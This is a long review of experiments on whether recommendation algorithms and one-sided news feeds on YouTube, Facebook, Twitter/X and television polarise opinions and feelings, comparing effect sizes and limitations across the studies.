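Some researchers change the slant of what reaches people, let them watch, ignore or unsubscribe as they please, and ask for their opinions before and after. This gives them evidence that a platform's records lack, since those don't show whether Ruth's reading changed her mind. It also leaves her free to skip what she is sent, unlike an experiment that hands her a single article. If the researchers assign the slant at random, they can test link 4, and also link 3 if they record what people go on to read. They can't test whether Ruth's own clicks would have slanted her feed.

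### A copy of YouTube with tilted recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States, the first on gun control and the other three on the minimum wage. The first three experiments had the same design.

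1. Participants answered questions about the issue. The researchers sorted them by their answers into a liberal third, a moderate third and a conservative third.
2. A week later, liberals watched a liberal video and conservatives a conservative one. Moderates watched one or the other, chosen at random.
3. Everyone then picked their next video from four that YouTube itself recommends alongside the first. For a random half of participants, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the opposite side. For the other half, three took the same side and one the opposite.
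4. They repeated this until they had watched up to five videos, then answered the questions again. They could skip the rest of any video after 30 seconds.

The recommendations favor the slant of the last video watched, so the tilt over a whole session is weaker than three to one. If a liberal picks the one conservative video on offer, three of the next four recommendations will be conservative. Someone who started with a liberal video and then picked at random would choose a liberal one 75% of the time at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average is 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system.

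The tilt did change what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and the share of conservative videos among conservatives' choices by 12. It also changed how long some moderates watched. With tilted recommendations, those who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in the third experiment, and those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in the first. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of these moderates leaned left, so the tilt gave the first group more of what they liked and the second group more of what they didn't. A platform that ranks videos by viewing time would have a reason to learn which slant each viewer prefers.

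People's own preference for agreement (link 1) was slight. Under both systems, liberals and conservatives watched their own side's videos only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had picked at random. With balanced recommendations, that means they chose their own side about 55% of the time, far below the 66% that Hart and colleagues' average implies. One reason may be that people couldn't always tell which side a video was on. In a separate test, participants guessed a video's leaning from the recommendation page better than chance, but found liberal videos on gun control particularly hard to identify.

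### What the tilt did to opinions

The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each of the three experiments had four groups: liberals, conservatives, moderates who started with a liberal video, and moderates who started with a conservative one. This gave twelve estimates of the tilt's effect on the score, two of which were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were in the third experiment, where tilted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the minimum wage and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with participants from a different survey company. The tilt had no consistent effect on trust in the media or on feelings towards the other party.

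These estimates are fairly precise. The smallest effect that each experiment could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which would be ordinary for this kind of scale, 0.02 to 0.04 is 0.08 to 0.16 s.d. The experiments therefore rule out a medium effect, but the less precise ones could have missed an effect of 0.1 s.d., which is typical of the persuasion experiments that Coppock describes.

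The first video had a bigger influence than the tilt. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, but only if their recommendations were tilted. This is because the first video influences all the later choices when recommendations are tilted. Two moderates who start on opposite sides and then pick at random will differ by about two videos out of five with tilted recommendations, but by only one with balanced recommendations. This comparison is the closest the study comes to putting two people in opposite filter bubbles, and their opinions did move apart modestly. It also resembles the model by Rossi and colleagues, in which early clicks determine which side a user's feed takes.

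A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory of YouTube. Participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or grew more so. Watching increasingly extreme videos made no detectable difference to anyone, although moderates again moved towards the side they were shown. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new. YouTube's real recommendations did not escalate, since extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones, which agrees with the audits that used bots.

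### How much exposure was there?

The average session lasted 23 minutes, which Liu and colleagues argue is long for persuasion research. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. In one study, political videos averaging 52 seconds changed people's views on immigration and welfare.

But both groups spent most of the session watching similar things. Across four choices, a difference of 6 or 12 percentage points amounts to about a quarter or half of a video. Each video lasted under five minutes, so the tilted system replaced roughly one to two minutes of opposing material with agreeing material. The experiment is good evidence that a realistic tilt in recommendations does little to change opinions in one sitting, partly because people's own choices limit how much it changes what they watch. It is weaker evidence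 about what would happen to someone whose viewing became thoroughly one-sided.

Another limit is that the recommendations depended on the current video and not on the person's viewing history. The study covers two familiar issues, and it could not have detected a strong effect on a small, susceptible minority. It also does not show whether opinions change later, as people think over what they have seen. In an earlier draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) mention a further survey a week after two of the experiments, which they did not analyse because they had found no substantial immediate effects.

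### New subscriptions on Facebook

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, changed the real feeds of Facebook users and followed the users for about two months. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, a random third were offered subscriptions to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the New York Times, and another third to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal. The rest got no offer. To accept, people clicked Facebook's ordinary "Like Page" button. Nobody paid them to subscribe or reminded them to read anything, and Facebook's algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

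Among people offered outlets that matched their political views, 59% subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% of those offered opposing outlets, an odds ratio of about 1.6. People again preferred news they agreed with, but nearly half of those offered the other side's news accepted it when subscribing took one click. Levy had told participants that subscribing could show them new perspectives, which may have made the opposing outlets more appealing.

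The algorithm then widened the gap. Levy used a browser extension to record the feeds of a smaller group. Over two weeks, offering people agreeing outlets added 64 posts from those outlets to the average feed, while offering opposing outlets added only 31. If posts had been in proportion to take-up, the second figure would have been about 52. This estimate is rough because the take-up rates come from the whole sample and some people subscribed to more outlets than others. But Levy's own analysis, which compares people who had subscribed, also finds that Facebook showed fewer posts from opposing outlets. Levy thinks this is probably because the algorithm personalises news according to users' behaviour and apparent interests.

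This is some of the best evidence for link 2. It comes from subscriptions that resulted from a random offer, unlike the records of what Facebook users' friends shared. It also contrasts with the recent findings about X, where the feed seemed to favour posts that clashed with users' values. Whether an algorithm shows people more content they agree with probably depends on the platform and on which kinds of engagement the algorithm rewards.

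The new posts also changed what people read elsewhere. Offering people opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79% over two weeks, from 1.7 to about 3. Offering agreeing outlets raised visits by 21%, from 13.2 to about 15.9. People did not compensate by visiting other sites with the same slant less often. Levy estimates that when a subscriber's feed became one standard deviation more conservative, the news sites they visited became 0.31 s.d. more conservative. This result estimates the strength of link 3, at least for news read on a computer, and it means that about two-thirds of a change in the feed's slant does not carry over to the rest of a person's online news.

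After two months, 17,635 people answered another survey. The slant of the outlets had no detectable effect on an index of 20 questions about political issues and politicians, but it did affect feelings. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on affective polarisation than people offered agreeing ones, and the difference was 0.06 for those who actually subscribed. On a scale from 0 to 100, subscribing to opposing outlets narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by about one degree. This is a tiny change for an individual, but the same gap grew by only 4 to 11 degrees among Americans between 1996 and 2016, depending on which survey respondents are counted.

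Comparisons with the group that got no offer suggest that outlets with opposing views made people warmer towards the other party, while outlets that shared their views had little effect. Levy treats this result with caution because people who got no offer were more likely to complete the final survey (49% against 46%). If the result is right, Ruth's feed affects her feelings mainly through the posts it leaves out. The experiments by Guess and Coppock suggested something similar about opinions.

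### A partisan homepage

Researchers can also change what people see, without forcing them to read it, by changing their browser's homepage. Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021), in *The consequences of online partisan media*, asked some participants to set their homepage to a left-leaning or right-leaning news site. According to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust in mainstream* (2021), the researchers followed 1,037 internet users from July 2018 to October 2019 and interviewed them seven times. Those in the two partisan groups kept the new homepage for a month and also signed up for newsletters.

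The change made people's news more partisan, but Guess and colleagues found little evidence that it affected their opinions or feelings about the parties. With roughly 345 people in each group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about ±0.15 standard deviations, so an effect the size of Levy's would have been undetectable.

They did find that both the left-wing and right-wing homepages reduced trust in the mainstream media for up to a year. If distrust is one reason people avoid opposing sources, one-sided news could strengthen link 1 by changing whom people believe, even if it doesn't first change their views on taxes or immigration. In Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), Guess suggests, more hopefully, that platforms could use similar defaults to promote nonpartisan news.

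### Paying people to follow the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, found that adding the other side's posts to Republicans' feeds moved them further from the middle. This is the opposite of what we would expect if one-sided feeds polarise people.

In October 2017, researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account for Republicans shared 24 messages a day from liberal politicians, commentators, news organisations and campaign groups, and the one for Democrats shared messages from their conservative equivalents. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages. About 57% of the Republicans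 and 65% of the Democrats accepted the offer.

Republicans assigned to the liberal account became more conservative on policy by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. Judging by the published figures, chance might also explain the difference between the parties, so the study doesn't establish that Republicans react differently from Democrats.

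Accounts of the experiment sometimes quote a much larger effect of 0.59 s.d., which is the estimate for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly. It is calculated from the average shift of 0.12 points among all 316 Republicans assigned to the account, on the assumption that the messages affected only those 53. That assumption is sensible for people who refused to follow the account, but hardly for someone who read it for a month and got one question wrong. The estimate for everyone who followed it throughout, 0.19 points, is easier to defend.

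Nobody in the experiment followed an account from their own side, so the shift might have come from a month of extra political content of any kind. Bail and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more women and ethnic minorities, or to hearing from political elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters.

Later experiments have mostly not found such a reaction. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* reports an experiment with 958 Americans that deliberately used news from the far end of the other side. Levy's far larger experiment found that opposing outlets slightly improved feelings towards the other party. Republicans may well have moved to the right in Bail and colleagues' study, but it would be unwise to expect the same effect from opposing news in general.

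### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

The experiment that exposed people to the most opposing news used television. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, paid regular viewers of Fox News to watch CNN in September 2020, two months before a presidential election. As they told Picot in an interview for *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN, and asked people there which hours they would be willing to watch CNN. Of the 763 who agreed, a random group then received $15 an hour to do so for four weeks, provided they passed quizzes about the programmes. They got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they watched nearly six hours a week, or about 23 hours in all. That is 60 times as long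 as the average session on the copy of YouTube.

The participants moved towards CNN's version of events. The Yale Alumni Magazine reports that they were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also rated Donald Trump 3 points lower on a 100-point scale. But they did not change their party, their vote, or their attitudes on race, climate change and policing.

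Broockman and Kalla attribute these effects largely to what each channel leaves out, which they call partisan coverage filtering. Fox said little about Trump's failures during the pandemic, and CNN said little about the agreements Trump had brokered between Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Viewers could judge every report fairly and still end up with a lopsided picture. CNN viewers also became 0.20 s.d. more likely to think that Fox would hide Trump's mistakes, but they did not come to like CNN more.

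Most of them went back to Fox once the payments stopped, and the effects faded within about two months.

### Seven months of opposing news in Türkiye

*Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment in Türkiye, where the government controls most of the mainstream media. The researchers assigned most of their 4,720 participants either to a control group or to an outlet on the opposite political side. Those assigned an outlet followed it on social media for seven months, received its headlines once a week through an app, and could win rewards in monthly quizzes.

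Opponents of the government who were assigned pro-government news became 5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, and rated the government's performance 0.18 standard deviations higher. Supporters assigned to anti-government news became 6 points less likely to vote for the ruling party, but were no more likely to choose the opposition. Only the effects of pro-government news were still visible a year later.

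After four months, people assigned to pro-government outlets felt somewhat worse about the ruling party, as a backfire effect would predict, but by seven months this had reversed. Affective polarisation fell at first and then returned to its original level. If Bowles and colleagues had stopped at four months, they would have reported a backlash over policy and a fall in affective polarisation, and both conclusions would have been misleading.

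### Why the experiments disagree

The table gives effects in standard deviations where the published figures allow it.

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Opinions | Feelings about parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tilted instead of balanced recommendations | About 23 minutes | No detectable effect in 10 of 12 groups; 0.03 and 0.05 on a 0–1 scale in two | No consistent effect |
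| Levy | Opposing instead of agreeing outlets on Facebook | Two months | No detectable effect | 0.03 s.d. less polarised (0.06 for subscribers) |
| Guess and colleagues | Partisan homepage | One month | Little evidence of an effect | Little evidence of an effect |
| Bail and colleagues | Opposing messages on Twitter | One month | Republicans 0.11 s.d. towards their own side; Democrats no significant change | Not the main outcome |
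| Broockman and Kalla | CNN for viewers of Fox News | Four weeks | 6–7 percentage points towards CNN's version on some questions | Trump 3 points lower out of 100; no fall in affective polarisation |
| Bowles and colleagues | Opposing outlets in Türkiye | Seven months | Government's performance rated 0.18 s.d. higher after pro-government news; no change after anti-government news | Less polarised at four months, no difference at seven |

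Bail and colleagues and Broockman and Kalla both paid participants and ran their experiments for about a month, but people moved away from the messages in the first experiment and towards them in the second. Length of exposure therefore doesn't explain the difference, and payment can't fully explain it. The amount of material doesn't explain it either, since the Fox viewers saw the most and were persuaded.

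The two teams paid different kinds of participants. Broockman and Kalla randomised only people who had already agreed to watch CNN, which excluded anyone unwilling to do so. Bail and colleagues' participants agreed to follow an account without knowing its politics, and some of them spent a month reading posts they would never have chosen. Gruffydd-Jones likewise found a backlash only among Chinese readers who hadn't picked the hostile article. Levy's subscribers, like Broockman and Kalla's viewers, had agreed to the outlets they got. A feed that mixes in opposing posts may be closer to Bail and colleagues' experiment than to the others, though its users can skip those posts without losing an $11 payment.

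The source may also matter. A news programme contains facts that a viewer hasn't heard, while a politician's tweet often attacks the viewer's side and contains little information. In Türkiye, pro-government outlets covered a wider range of stories than their rivals, and participants found them more informative and entertaining than they had expected. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other by randomly varying who sends the opposing messages and whether people asked for them.

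### Would years of exposure do more?

Defenders of the filter bubble theory can reply that they wouldn't expect a feed to change people in 23 minutes. Ruth has used her feed for years, and small effects may add up.

Whether they do depends on how quickly each one fades. Suppose every ten days of one-sided posts moves her opinion by 0.02 s.d., and half of whatever has built up disappears over the following ten days. The total then approaches a ceiling:

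long-run effect = effect of ten days / (1 − share that remains) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.04

After a month she would already be at 0.035. If persuasion fades like this, a month-long experiment measures nearly the full effect that a lifetime of exposure could have, and the reply fails.

Suppose instead that half of each effect disappears quickly and the other half is permanent. She then gains 0.01 s.d. every ten days, or about 0.36 in a year. Coppock's experiments with newspaper opinion pieces fit this pattern better, at least in the short term, since the effect that remained after ten days was still there after a month.

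Even Levy's experiment is too small to exclude a slow build-up. With nearly 6,000 people in each group, the margin of error is close to 0.04 s.d. before any statistical adjustments. An effect of 0.03 s.d. every two months could have gone undetected, and if none of it faded, it would add up to 0.18 s.d. in a year.

However, there are reasons to doubt that agreeable posts keep shifting opinions at the same rate. The hundredth post in favour of rent control will seldom contain an argument that Ruth hasn't already seen. Permanent shifts of 0.01 s.d. every ten days would also add up to 1.8 s.d. in five years, and if most users moved that far, surveys would show political opinions diverging rapidly on every issue that people discuss online.

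Years of like-minded news may instead have moved people as far as they will go before the experiments began. A little more would then change nothing, and researchers would wrongly conclude that such news is harmless. Taking it away would be a better test. Broockman and Kalla's experiment comes close, since it replaced some of what long-time Fox viewers watched with CNN. Their beliefs about current events shifted within a month and shifted back when they returned to Fox, as one would expect if some beliefs depend on continued exposure to one-sided news. Their party loyalty and their views on race and climate change stayed the same. Either Fox had not produced those attitudes, or a month was too short to undo them.

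The Turkish experiment is the only one here that lasted longer than two months, and it gives the reply some support, because the effects on political opinions became clear only towards the end. But those effects came from opposing news, and they made people more moderate. Longer experiments are also hard to sustain. In Levy's, the difference between the groups' reading shrank over twelve weeks as people gradually returned towards their old habits. An experiment lasting years would need continued control over what participants' feeds contained, which only the platforms have.

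## Experiments that change how live platforms rank posts

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let academics change what thousands of Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months. Other researchers have since changed feeds on X and YouTube without the companies' help. In all of these experiments, people scroll through real posts in their own accounts, and researchers compare groups whose posts are selected in different ways. The experiments mainly test link 4, whether a more one-sided feed changes attitudes. Switching an algorithm on or off also tests part of link 2, because it shows which posts the algorithm favours. None of the experiments can show whether the feeds users started with were the result of their own clicks.

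### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues, who had measured how one-sided Facebook feeds were, also tried to make some feeds more balanced. Their experiment included 23,377 American adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feed. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook gave a lower rank to everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups in the feeds of a randomly chosen half, including non-political posts such as holiday photographs. The researchers used the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some people with an almost empty feed.

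| | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources near the middle | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Posts seen per day | 267 | 255 |

Cross-cutting sources filled only about two-fifths of the space, so the changed feed was less like-minded without being full of opponents.

People in the changed group commented on, shared, clicked and liked fewer like-minded posts in total, because they saw fewer. But they were more likely to respond to each one they did see, and less likely to respond to each cross-cutting post. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that people seek out agreeable content whatever the algorithm does (link 1). The demotion of like-minded posts alone could also produce this pattern. Those posts now needed a higher score to appear, so the ones that did were probably those users were most likely to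 respond to anyway. Less engaging cross-cutting posts that had previously ranked too low to appear now got into the feed.

After the election, the researchers measured eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and how consistently people's opinions matched their own side's, and none changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (s.d.) of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on all eight. For affective polarisation, they could have detected an effect as small as 0.019 s.d., less than the 0.03 s.d. effect that Levy found when offering people news outlets that opposed their views instead of ones that shared them. They also made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people whose feeds had been especially like-minded, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

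This limits the possible size of one step in the causal chain, the effect of like-minded feeds on attitudes. The intervention made feeds 0.77 standard deviations less like-minded. If it changed attitudes by less than 0.12 standard deviations, then making a feed one standard deviation more like-minded would change them by less than about 0.16 standard deviations over three months, assuming the effect is proportional and equally strong in both directions.

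The change in political content was small, however. A typical user saw roughly ten political posts a day from their own side, so cutting like-minded posts by a third would remove three or four of them, along with several dozen posts about things like birthdays and dogs. Participants saw somewhat more politics than the typical user, so they probably lost more political posts than this estimate suggests.

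Levy's result may differ because participants in that study got new posts from news outlets, and the effect seemed to come from adding outlets that opposed their views rather than ones that agreed. Replacing posts that matched users' views with mostly neutral ones may have less effect.

Nyhan and colleagues also warn that adding like-minded posts might polarise people more than removing them depolarises people. They did not test this, for ethical reasons. The warning seems more relevant to people who haven't yet formed strong views, because in the experiments by Guess and Coppock, people with strong views on guns and the death penalty hardly changed them after seeing more evidence for their own side.

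### Chronological feeds and missing reshares

In another part of the project, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content.

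A third experiment removed posts that other users had reshared. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with one of the researchers.

The chronological feed is a poor test of life outside a filter bubble. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* notes that it contained more political posts from like-minded sources than the ranked feed did. If such posts polarise people, switching off the algorithm could have slightly increased polarisation while spending less time on Facebook slightly reduced it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The experiment shows that replacing the 2020 algorithm with a chronological feed would not have reduced polarisation within three months. The first experiment is the one that tests whether like-minded posts polarise people.

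AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable effect on polarisation, trust in mainstream media or belief in false claims, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

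While the 2020 experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the paper on chronological feeds did not report these changes. The baseline in that experiment was a ranked feed that differed from the one people normally got.

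Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate how much the emergency measures had affected the original result. After the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. The original paper had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78), roughly half the reported reduction. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began almost six weeks before the election.

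Bagchi and colleagues note that the original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them, according to Courthouse News. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the changes, and that academics who rely on a company's own classifiers produce results that others can't easily replicate.

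The emergency measures matter less for the experiment on like-minded sources. Both groups in that experiment had ranked feeds, so the measures presumably affected both, and the comparison between them is still fair. But Facebook may have been calmer than usual during the experiment. If the measures had already removed the most inflammatory posts from everyone's feed, cutting like-minded posts may have had a smaller effect than it normally would.

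Nyhan and colleagues had some protection from Meta's influence because they registered their analysis in advance, took no money from the company and had the final say over their text. However, Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* reports that Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. The company also knew when the experiments were running and could change its algorithm at any time.

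### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, didn't need X's permission because they used a setting available to every user. In 2023, users could choose between the chronological Following feed and the algorithmic For You feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them a small sum to stick to it for about seven weeks that summer. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the study contained two experiments, one in which some chronological users switched the algorithm on and another in which some algorithmic users switched it off.

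The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the setting they already had.

| | Switching on (1,206 people) | Switching off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
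| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant except the last, and no effect of switching it off was. About 25% of people who switched it on considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect from switching off. Judging by the published figures, the margin of error for the combined measure was about 0.045 s.d., so a shift of 0.12 to the left would have been obvious.

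Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also cut posts by news organisations from 27% of the feed to 11%, and raised posts by political activists from 22% to 27%. Some people who turned on the algorithmic feed began to follow the conservative activists they saw there, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had turned on the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

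This would explain why switching off the algorithmic feed has no effect. Someone who has used it for years has already followed accounts it promoted and will keep seeing them under any setting, so the algorithm still partly shapes their chronological feed. If the same happens on Facebook, the experiment with chronological feeds could have missed effects the algorithm had already produced.

But the accounts people newly followed can't explain the whole shift in opinion. After the experiment, 11.7% of the people who had switched the algorithmic feed on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. If only these additional followers had changed their minds, each would have had to move by about 3 standard deviations to produce an average shift of 0.12 standard deviations. People who already followed conservatives may have added more of them, but most of the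 effect probably came directly from reading the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. The data on who people followed cover only 556 of the 1,206 people in the first experiment.

Another possible explanation for the difference is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same results, but they acknowledge they can't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. People who dislike algorithms enough to turn them off may also react to them differently.

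### A shift in one direction

If X's algorithm worked by amplifying confirmation bias, it should have moved Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right, with little change in the average. A general shift to the right suggests instead that the algorithm favoured right-wing content, whatever the user's politics.

The feeds mostly support this reading. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one, which made their feeds less one-sided. For Republicans and independents together, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm therefore seems to have had a general tilt to the right. But in both groups, it promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than opposing ones, as link 2 predicts.

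Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly changed among Democrats, but the sample was too small to establish this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the gap between the parties' opinions may have widened. Confirmation bias could have contributed if Democrats dismissed the additional conservative posts and others accepted them. But the conservative share rose by less than two percentage points, which seems too little to move Republicans and independents very far. The replacement of reporters by activists was a much bigger change and may have mattered more.

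The X and Facebook results differ less than they appear to. An effect of 0.12 s.d. is about the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so slightly smaller effects on some of their outcomes would be consistent with both experiments. The two teams also measured different things. Most of the Facebook outcomes recorded how closely people kept to their own side's views. If a feed moved everyone to the right, conservatives would score higher on such a measure and liberals lower, and the average might not change. Nyhan and colleagues checked liberals and conservatives separately and found no significant differences, but such comparisons are less precise. Neither team found any effect on affective polarisation.

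### Hostile posts

Agreement may be the wrong thing to measure. The posts "Rents in my street have doubled" and "anyone who opposes a rent freeze wants children to sleep in the street" both fit Ruth's views, but only the second gives her a reason to hate the other side.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested how hostile posts affected 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the feed.

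After three days without changes, the extension spent a week altering the feeds of randomly chosen participants.

- In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. The treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that fitted the user's own politics. The treated group saw 23% more hostile content and ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

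Both effects are about 0.1 standard deviations if the ratings had a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, which is ordinary for such a scale. Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of change in American attitudes. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between the parties. People also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling when their feeds had more hostile posts, and less so when there were fewer, but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

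These results show that a change in ranking can affect how people feel about the other party within days. The size of the effect is less certain, with margins of error that run from just above zero to more than 4 degrees. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile. The first experiment removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the second added about four, yet the effects were nearly the same size. Chance could easily explain this, but the position of the added posts could also explain it, as could a tendency for the first few hostile posts to account for most of the effect.

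The follow-up was the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Piccardi and colleagues also asked only about warmth towards the other party, which is half of affective polarisation as usually defined.

The Facebook experiment may have found no effect because it removed little hostility from people's feeds. Cutting like-minded sources reduced uncivil posts by only about one a day, leaving about 85% of them in place. The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but one post a day is far fewer than 15. A feed could also polarise people by showing them hostility from the other side, as X may have done when its algorithm favoured posts that provoked replies. In that case, confirmation bias would contribute little to the polarisation.

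The posts that Piccardi and colleagues added were hostile and also agreed with the reader's politics, so the study cannot separate the effects of hostility and agreement. Perhaps people became colder because they saw their own side insulting the other, which would mean that echo chambers do harm when their members are angry. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups that saw more civil agreeing posts, hostile agreeing posts, civil opposing posts or hostile opposing posts. Present evidence suggests that hostility is more likely than agreement to cause bad feeling, because changing exposure to hostile posts had an effect and reducing like-minded posts did not.

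The experiment gives no reason to think that users would reject a calmer feed. Their rates of liking and sharing did not change significantly, nor did the time they spent on X. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. But political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, so an algorithm that favors engagement could still spread hostile posts by promoting political content in general.

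### Steering YouTube towards news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to add news videos to users' YouTube histories. For two weeks in the winter of 2022–23, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes while the browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, and a third saw no change. The analysis covered 1,188 people.

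The banner had no measurable effect. The hidden videos raised the share of news in people's recommendations from 8% to 16%, and in what they watched from 4.5% to 19%. In the week after the hidden videos stopped, news still made up 19% of recommendations but only 9% of viewing. Yu and colleagues suggest that people were less interested in news over Christmas.

This is good evidence for part of link 2, since YouTube adjusted its recommendations to a viewing history that the researchers had altered. It also supports link 3, because people watched more of what YouTube recommended. But users kept their own tastes. Before the intervention, YouTube recommended videos with an average slant of 0.35 to very conservative users (positive numbers are conservative), but the videos they watched averaged 0.59. Balanced input made both the recommendations and the videos watched less conservative, but a gap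 between them remained.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how strongly recommendations and viewing affected each other from one day to the next. A rise of one percentage point in the share of news recommended led to a rise of 0.16 points in the share watched. A rise of one point in the share watched led to a rise of only 0.02 points in recommendations. If those figures are right, very little of an initial push returns after a full round:

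1 × 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032 points

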